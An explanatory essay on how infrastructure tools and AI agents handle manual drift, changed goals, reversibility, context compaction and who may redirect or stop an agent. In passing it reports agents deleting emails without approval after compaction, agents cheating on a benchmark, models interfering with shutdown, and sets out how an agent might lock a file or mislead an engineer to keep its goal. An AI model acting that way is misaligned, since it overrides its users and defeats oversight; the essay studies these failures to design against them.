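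The test covered 372 cases in five public Terraform projects, which had between 47 and 1,930 resources. Most scenarios came from Amazon's operating instructions, such as how to switch on monitoring for a machine. For each case, a language model wrote a changed version of the project's code. The researchers deployed this version from a separate workspace, so the cloud changed while the original code stayed the same. NSync then had to update the original code, and the changed version served as the answer key.

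The baseline was an agent with the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ordinary tools for editing files and running commands.

| | Correct on one attempt | Correct on at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The improvement is large, but a single run of NSync still produces a wrong patch about one time in five. With three attempts, somebody has to work out which patch is correct. NSync also keeps notes on its past successes, which raised its single-attempt average from 76 to 80 percent, though they lowered it from 70 to 65 percent on one of the five projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, so a current one might do better with either set of tools.

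Some of the baseline agent's failures came from relying on `terraform plan`, which treats the code as correct and so lists a person's change as something to reverse. The agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the old code, which would have undone the change it was supposed to record. NSync's report lists only the resources that changed and where they belong in the code. Without that report, NSync's success rate within three attempts on one project fell from 98 to 60 percent. Anyone who gives an agent a list of differences should check whether the list treats one side as correct.

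The main objection to NSync is that knowing what changed doesn't settle whether to accept it. NSync assumes that every change belongs in the code, so if an intruder opened a network port, it would presumably update the code to keep the port open. Yang and colleagues leave separating good changes from bad ones to future work. All 372 cases were changes that NSync was supposed to adopt, so the results can't show how often it would adopt a bad one.

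NSync also discards some of the evidence that would help decide whether to keep a change. Yang and colleagues count account details as noise, and NSync removes timestamps before the model sees the calls. An account name and a time could show, for example, that the engineer on call made the change eight minutes into an incident. A team could attach both to each patch and have a person decide whether the change should stay before the patch enters the code. NSync would still translate the calls into a patch, which it does quite well.

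### Whose change should win

In GitOps, the declaration usually takes precedence over changes to the live system. Red Hat, which sells Kubernetes software, recommends that when the live system drifts, automation should reapply the state in Git or alert the operations team. One reason to favor the declaration is that a second person has usually reviewed it and its history is available. However, someone looking at the actual problem may have changed the live system for a good reason, an argument for keeping the live state that NSync adopts in full.

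A third possibility is that the newest change takes precedence. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.4 uses this rule for instructions. If a user's newer instruction conflicts with an earlier one, the model follows the newer one, but newer instructions don't override constraints on safety, honesty, privacy and permissions.

Choosing the newer value works for the engineer, whose change to ten copies is more recent than the three in the file. It would also work if a team lowered the declared count to three this morning to save money and the agent found ten copies left over from last month. But the agent has to check when somebody last changed the line that sets the count. If a colleague corrected a comment in the same file today, the file will have today's modification date even though the three may be a year old.

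The newest change may be an intruder's, a mistake or a stale write, so it is better to check first who is allowed to set the value, and to use recency only to choose between people with equal authority. For example, if the engineer on call and the reviewers of the file are both allowed to set the number of copies, and she chose ten after they chose three, the value should stay at ten.

In an emergency, though, the person who fixes the problem may not be the one on the list. A team can prepare for this by letting whoever is on call set certain values for a limited time. Permission lists also go out of date when people change jobs. If a known colleague who is not on the list changes a value, the agent should ask before treating the change as unauthorised.

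The agent shouldn't treat its own opinion about the right number of copies as a competing change, but it may have evidence that the engineer needs. Suppose each copy opens ten connections to a database that accepts only 80. Ten copies need 100 connections, so some requests will fail for a different reason. The agent should tell her this and let her choose between eight copies and a larger database.

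### When undoing is right

Tampering is the clearest case for undoing a change. If an unknown account has opened a port and switched off the security log, almost certainly nobody responsible for the system wanted this. By the figures above, undoing is better than asking once the agent is more than 98 percent sure that the change is wrong. Before undoing anything, the agent should save a copy of the logs and the altered settings, because investigators will need them. It should also alert a person, since an intruder who still has access can make the change again.

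A slip is harder to recognise, but sometimes the person's own words reveal it. Suppose an employee changes the shop's return period from 30 days to 600 and attaches the message "returns now 60 days". The agent can be almost certain that she typed an extra zero. It should correct the number to 60, rather than restore the old 30, and tell her, or, if she is available, ask her first.

Some settings deserve protection no matter who changes them. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the settings file inside a project can't redirect Codex's credentials or change how it logs in to a model provider. Codex ignores such settings there and prints a warning when it starts, and users have to put them in their own configuration file. This is sensible because people often download projects from strangers, whose settings files could otherwise send a user's work to the wrong server.

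The warning matters because a developer with a legitimate reason for the setting might otherwise spend hours trying to work out why the lines had no effect, not knowing that Codex ignores them. An agent that undoes a change to a protected setting should likewise report what it undid and explain how to make the change properly.

If a wrongly undone change is easy to restore, the agent can act first and ask afterwards. Suppose somebody has exposed a database to the internet. Wrongly closing the connection does only 5 units of harm, because a colleague can request it again, while leaving it open by mistake does 10 units an hour. With the same 0.23 chance that the change was a mistake, closing the connection at once does 0.77 × 5 = 3.85 units of harm on average. Asking first does 2 units, plus an average of 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 for every hour without a reply. If the agent expects to wait more than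 about 48 minutes, it should close the connection first.

The agent also has to undo only the change in question. In Git, `git reset --hard` discards all uncommitted edits to tracked files, and `git checkout --` can discard all uncommitted edits to a single file. If the employee also rewrote two paragraphs on the returns page, restoring the whole file to fix one number would erase the rewritten paragraphs, and Git usually can't recover them. OpenAI's Codex prompts forbid both commands unless the user requests or approves them.

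### Pauses, ignored fields and overrides that expire

People shouldn't have to rely on an agent's judgement every time they make a change by hand, so a team can also give them a way to tell the software to leave something alone. The broadest way is to pause all correction, as GitLab's engineers do when they suspend Flux during an incident. A narrower way is to exclude one field, such as the number of copies, and let correction continue everywhere else. A third way is to use an *override*, a temporary value that replaces the declared one until a set time.

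| Mechanism | What it protects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Every change to whatever the agent or controller manages | Slips and tampering survive too, and somebody has to remember to end the pause |
| Ignored field | Every future change to that field | Nobody corrects a slip in that field, even a year later |
| Override that expires | One value, for a limited time | It may expire at a bad moment |

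A pause suits an incident when nobody knows yet which settings will have to change. An ignored field suits a value that another person or system always controls, such as the number of copies when an autoscaler sets it. An override fits the engineer's ten copies best because she knows which value she needs and roughly how long she needs it.

The target is the override value o until the override expires at time T, and the declared value d from then on. With d = 3, o = 10 and T set to 18:00 on Friday, a controller would replace crashed copies to keep ten running until that time, then go back to three without anyone having to remember to undo the override.

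But if demand is still 700 requests a second on Friday evening, going back to three copies leaves 400 of them unanswered. So ending an override shouldn't always restore the old value. When an override on the number of copies ends, the agent could check demand and ask the engineer. For extra logging or an open port, restoring the old value automatically is usually safer, because people forget about those and little breaks when they disappear. It also helps to have overrides end during working hours, when somebody can deal with any problems.

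The expiry time belongs in software, such as a scheduled job, because an agent's session may have ended long before Friday. A note about the override in the agent's prompt can't restart the agent when the override expires.

Whatever the agent decides, the next session or the next colleague needs to know why. For the ten copies, the record might read:

At 20:14, the agent found ten copies running, although the file specified three. The change had come from the on-call engineer's account at 20:06. The agent decided to keep ten copies until 18:00 on Friday, then check demand and ask her, because demand was 900 requests a second and three copies could handle only 300. It reported this to the operations channel.

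Without this record, another agent might find the same difference an hour later and ask the same question, or remove the seven copies.

A team can also use its records to replace invented probabilities with counts. Suppose an agent has asked about 50 changes to the number of copies, and four of them (8 percent) turned out to be slips. The expected loss from leaving such a change is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, which is less than the 2 for asking a question, so the agent can stop asking about the number of copies and report what it finds. If security settings had the same share of slips, the expected loss from leaving a change would be 0.08 × 200 = 16, so the agent should keep asking about those.

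## Changing or withdrawing a goal while the agent is working

The engineer who wants ten copies can also change the declaration itself. A controller handles this easily because it plans only one pass ahead, and it starts seven more copies on its next pass. An AI agent may be forty steps into a plan for the old goal, and the results of some of those steps may have reached people who will never see the new goal.

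Suppose the online shop asks an agent to launch a sale with 20 percent off headphones. The agent reads the sales figures, drafts a sale page, emails 4,000 customers, and pays a printer $300 for flyers. Then the manager changes the discount to 15 percent. The agent now has to:

1. learn that the goal has changed;
2. stop whatever it has queued or delegated for the old goal;
3. work out which finished steps conflict with the new goal;
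4. undo those steps, or make up for them, where it can;
5. plan again from the situation as it now is.

If the manager cancels the sale instead, she has to decide what happens to the finished work. An agent that simply stops will leave the sale page online, and customers will keep ordering at the lower price. She can avoid this by telling the agent to stop and take the page down. Some work shouldn't stop immediately. For example, an agent moving customer records between two databases should finish or reverse the current batch before it stops.

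### Changes that arrive partway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues tested the first of these steps and some of the last in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026). They gave agents 165 tasks on test websites and had a simulated user add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. The user's message arrived at 60 percent of the length of an uninterrupted run.

In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it updated the starting point and recalculated both routes.

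Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, reached the final goal in about 55 percent of the tasks with an added requirement, and Mistral Large 3 in about 23 percent. Some of those failures probably weren't caused by the change, since agents can fail such tasks even without an interruption. The models are also about a year old. More importantly, the changes never invalidated earlier progress, so the agents never had to correct an email or recover a payment.

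### Steps that an agent can and can't take back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, a paper from April, sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them:

| Class | Can the agent undo it? | In the headphone sale |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | There is nothing to undo | Reading the sales figures |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Drafting the page |
| Compensable | No, but it can do something that makes the result acceptable | Emailing customers, then sending a correction |
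| Irreversible | No, or only at a prohibitive cost | Paying for flyers that the printer has already printed |

(They call the read-only class "idempotent", which is confusing, because an action that is idempotent in the usual sense can still change something.)

An agent can adapt to a changed or withdrawn goal only as far as its earlier actions can be reversed. A better model can't unsend an email. This limit is nearly true by definition, but it means that the tools and the order of the steps matter as much as the planner. If a shop's email tool holds every message for an hour, the agent can cancel an email during that hour. If the agent leaves the flyers until last, the shop's manager has longer to change her mind about them.

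Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio ρ, the share of the available tools that are read-only or reversible. They conclude that a run of n actions contains on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with an unavoidable cost. That doesn't follow, because an agent doesn't use all its tools equally often. The sale agent has four tools, two of which are read-only or reversible, so ρ is 0.5. If it takes 40 actions and only two are irreversible, an email and a payment, the formula predicts at least 20 actions with an unavoidable cost. There are at most two, because even the email and the payment have such a cost only if they conflict with the new goal.

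Their method for handling a change finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new goal. The agent keeps everything before that step, undoes or compensates for that step and everything after it, and makes a new plan. In the sale, that step is the email. The draft page came before the email, so the agent keeps it, even though it still shows 20 percent. The method doesn't check reversible steps for conflicts, so the agent has to notice this one when it makes the new plan.

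Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to any other point would take at least as much work, under assumptions such as that going back further never takes less work. The proof compares only points to return to, and undoing selected steps could take less work. For example, if the agent had booked a photographer after sending the email, the method would cancel the booking, although the sale still needs a photographer.

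### Rolling back, restarting or carrying on

To test the method, Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, which simulates three assignments: planning an event, arranging a trip, and publishing a report. They varied the share of reversible tools (100, 75, 50 or 25 percent) and the kind of change (an addition, a restriction, a substitution, a cancellation or a new order of priorities). The change arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. A language model scored the result from 1 to 5.

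These are the results with real models, from 144 runs per row for DeepSeek-V3 and 60 for Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Response to the change | DeepSeek-V3: score | DeepSeek-V3: steps discarded | Claude Haiku 4.5: score | Claude Haiku 4.5: steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Rolled back to the conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 2.07 | 1.00 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 | 2.48 | 13.57 |
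| Added it to the goal and carried on | 2.78 | 0 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |

With DeepSeek-V3, rolling back worked about as well as restarting and discarded far fewer steps, but it used more tokens (about 137,000 per run, compared with about 117,000). With Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored no better than ignoring the change, and restarting scored better than either. With GPT-4o-mini, rolling back scored only 0.03 points higher than carrying on. Zhai and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't plan well enough after a rollback to benefit from it.

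The kind of change mattered too. On DeepSeek-V3, carrying on did about as well as rolling back for additions (3.63 against 3.60). This makes sense because an addition like "also invite the marketing team" rarely makes finished work wrong. For restrictions, such as a new spending limit, rolling back was clearly better (2.72 against 1.92).

The breakdown by share of reversible tools is less trustworthy. Carrying on scored 3.70, 2.78, 2.96 and 2.92 at the four levels. If each level had the same number of trials, the overall score would be 3.09, but it is given as 2.78.

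Zhai and colleagues also ran 29,310 simulations with a deterministic program in place of a language model. After five successive changes, rolling back discarded about 2.7 steps and restarting about 11. In a plan of 60 steps, rolling back discarded about one step and restarting about 40. The simulations show how many steps each method discards, but not whether a language model would do good work afterwards.

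### How much of the plan to rewrite

After a goal changes, the agent may only have to correct one number, or it may need a new plan. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, September 2026) studied how much of a running plan an agent should be free to revise. The user's goal stayed the same in that study, so its evidence on changed goals is indirect.

In their experiments, an agent had written a program to carry out its task. While the program ran, a reviewer using the same language model had one of three permissions. It could only let the program continue, it could also edit the data in the next tool call, or it could also replace the rest of the program. The table shows how many tasks succeeded, with ranges where the researchers repeated the test:

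| Tasks | Continue only | Also edit the next call | Also replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, reviewer reasons at length | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, fast reviewer | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 household tasks, fast reviewer | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 household tasks, fast reviewer | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks in simulated apps | 414 | 413 | 416 |

Permission to rewrite helped on the file tasks when the reviewer reasoned at length. In one task, the reviewer replaced a program that read student records one at a time, and would have run out of its 100 tool calls, with one that read them in batches. Elsewhere, permission to rewrite barely helped or made results worse, and the small gain on the app tasks came with an extra allowance of calls. A reasoning reviewer with full permission also got all 87 household tasks right, but produced about 30 times as much output as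 simply continuing.

A reviewer can also rewrite too often. In two failed runs of a task about sorting files by date, the reviewer replaced the program 71 and 62 times. When Ning and colleagues let each replacement run undisturbed, 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 reached the goal. But protecting each new program from replacement for five calls didn't help in a test on 20 freshly written programs. The model's output fell by 19 percent, and successes fell from 14 to 13. These results suggest letting an agent replace its whole plan when its goal changes, but there is no good rule yet for when it should stop reconsidering.

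### How an old goal comes back

An agent can also return to an old goal after accepting a new one, for example when someone resumes a saved session. Claude Code allows one goal per session, and a new goal replaces the old one. If a session ends with a goal still active, Anthropic's documentation says that resuming the session restores the goal but resets the turn count, timer and token count. If an engineer closes a session on Friday with a goal of three copies, and a colleague changes the file to ten over the weekend, the session resumes on Monday with a goal of three. Typing `/goal` alone displays the active goal, and `/goal clear` removes it.

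Summaries are a bigger problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation gets too long, the software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. The method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original request word for word and replaces nearly everything after it with a summary. The agent would therefore still see the full request for 20 percent off, but it would see the change to 15 percent only if the summary mentioned it. Codex's summarising prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, lists progress, decisions, constraints, preferences and next steps as things to include, but not which goal is currently in force.

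*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what such summaries leave out, using 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what not to do or touch. A withdrawal, such as "don't send the emails after all", is an instruction about what not to do.

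The losses add up, because each summary builds on the one before. On a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.9 of them on average and the tenth 1.9. Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. (Lost rules don't explain why agents cheated on this benchmark, since the cheating began before the first summary.)

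In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction in the next message, the number fell to 13. Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept 17 percent of such instructions on average, while a separate list that the software added back after each summary kept over 90 percent.

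Neither study changed the goal, but the same remedy should work when a goal changes. The current goal belongs in a file or setting outside the conversation, and software should show it to the agent again after every summary.

Notes based on the old goal can do harm even after the goal has changed. An agent told to offer a 20 percent discount on headphones, and expecting $40,000 of sales, may have noted that the discount will cost $8,000. Lowering the discount to 15 percent reduces that cost to $6,000 but doesn't update the note. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with facts instead of goals. After a correction, agents answered 90.7 percent of questions correctly if an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6 percent if the researchers removed it.

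*Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends storing the old and new values with their dates and who set them. But it also cites research in which agents recalled a user's correction but still violated it most of the time. The procurement agents made a similar mistake when they read a correct checklist and then repeated a finished step.

### Helpers that are still working on the old goal

Agents often hand parts of a task to helper agents. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the main agent writes a prompt and the helper works in a separate conversation. If a helper is translating the sale page when the manager changes the discount, it keeps translating "20 percent" until somebody tells it about the change. According to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), existing methods adjust a helper's task only after the helper has finished.

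The main agent may also have altered the goal when passing it to the helpers. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that main agents often added details that weren't in the user's request, so a helper could answer its own prompt correctly and still get the user's question wrong. When a goal changes, sending every helper the new wording is therefore safer than sending "now 15 percent" and relying on each one to fit it into a prompt the user never saw.

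Sometimes the main agent should stop a helper. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) includes a rule for cancelling subtasks that another helper's findings have made obsolete, but warns that cancelling wastes the work already done. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sensibly adds that cancelling a subtask doesn't count as completing it, and that a replacement has to start from what the agent has already committed. If the sale has a budget of $500 and the agent has spent $300 on flyers, the new plan gets the remaining $200.

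### Version numbers on goals

The manager can't tell from a report of "done" whether the agent finished the new goal or the old one. Kubernetes solves this by giving each declaration a `generation` number, which a status report can include as `observedGeneration` to show which version it is based on. In an example from Kubernetes' *Condition*, the declaration is at 12 and the report at 9, so the report is out of date. Kubernetes' *KEP-5067* proposes the same for pods, the small groups of programs that Kubernetes starts and stops together, so that people can see which update a pod's status reflects.

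An AI agent's goal could carry a number in the same way. If the manager's change creates version 2 of the sale goal, she could read the reports like this:

| Report | What the manager can conclude |
|---|---|
| "Done", based on version 1 | The agent finished the 20 percent sale and may not know about the change |
| "In progress", based on version 2 | The agent has received the change |
| "Done", based on version 2 | The agent considers the 15 percent sale finished |

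The version number is more useful if it is also attached to every subtask and tool call. The email tool can then reject a message that a helper wrote for version 1. Ordinary code should attach the number, because an agent can mislabel its own work. Even a correct number shows only which text the agent received, not whether it followed that text, since the agent that ignored Randyland had also received the change.

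### Why an agent might resist a new goal

The agents discussed so far have only been slow or forgetful, but Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent with a fixed goal would have a reason to prevent changes to that goal. Nick Bostrom later called this tendency "goal-content integrity".

Suppose an agent's goal is to have exactly three copies running on as many of the next 30 days as possible, and it learns that the engineer is about to change the number in the file to ten. Three copies will run on all 30 days if the agent locks the file and on none if it lets her make the change, so locking the file is better by its current goal. An agent that expects to fail at its current goal once somebody replaces that goal has a reason to avoid the replacement, even if it fears nothing and doesn't value its own survival.

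The argument holds only if the agent judges the future by its present goal, foresees the change, has some means of preventing it, and cares about nothing that outweighs the gain. A Kubernetes controller doesn't foresee anything, so it accepts every new number. A language model can foresee a change if it reads "I'm switching to ten tomorrow" in a chat. Bostrom also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that others will trust only if it changes its goals. In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though the results depend a lot on the wording of the instructions.

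### Serving whatever people currently declare

The natural reply is to make the agent's target whatever number of copies the authorised person currently declares, rather than three. If xₜ is the number of copies running on day t and dₜ is the number declared for that day, the agent counts the days on which xₜ = dₜ. When the engineer changes three to ten, the agent counts days with ten copies from then on, so it seems to lose nothing from the change.

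Unfortunately, this makes the agent's score depend on what she declares. Suppose machines are scarce, so the agent could keep ten copies running on only 24 of the 30 days. It would score 24 if she declared ten and 30 if she stayed with three. It therefore has a reason to talk her out of the change, perhaps by exaggerating the expense, or to lock the file after all.

A designer could instead have the agent plan as if the current goal would never change. The agent would then have no incentive to prevent or encourage a change, because its plans wouldn't include one. But it would make no allowance for changes either. If a one-year contract for exactly three machines is slightly cheaper than a monthly one, it will sign for the year. To avoid this, it would need a separate preference for reversible steps.

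An agent without permission to edit the declaration can't change the goal directly, but it can still influence what the engineer decides. It should warn her if ten copies would overload the database, even though the warning influences her. But it could also mislead her without saying anything false, by mentioning every drawback of ten copies and none of three. A second source of information helps here, such as a cost dashboard that the agent doesn't write. In the off-switch game, the agent has a different reason to leave the decision to her, but only while it is unsure what she wants.

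### Who may change the goal

"Whoever is authorised" also needs a definition. A message that the sale is now 90 percent off could come from the manager, a colleague in another department, or text that a stranger hid in a product review.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a chain of command, partly to protect the assistant from malicious instructions hidden in websites. It also bars the assistant from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of its own. OpenAI adds in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The models should follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result.

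Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, but it gives top priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct Claude, including by shutting it down. Claude still need not "actively participate in projects that are morally abhorrent to it", Anthropic writes in a passage quoted in *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, because it says a fully obedient AI is only as good as the people at the top. Claude therefore shouldn't sabotage an order to stop a task, even though it may decline to start one.

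One commenter in the discussion *Claude's new constitution* objects that giving a model values makes faults harder to recognise. If a model is only supposed to follow instructions, any refusal is a warning sign, but if it is also supposed to have values, a refusal might mean that it is working as intended. This is a disadvantage, but a smaller one when an agent is told to stop than when it is told to start, because under Anthropic's rule an agent that resists a legitimate stop is clearly at fault. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi expects that Anthropic will have to amend the constitution and counts how it does so as an open problem.

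A company with one agent can settle most of this with a short list of who may stop the agent and who may redirect it. It makes sense to let more people stop it than redirect it. If a junior employee wrongly pauses the headphone sale, the shop loses a few hours of orders. If she could also rewrite the goal, anyone who stole her password could make the agent email 4,000 customers about a 90 percent discount.
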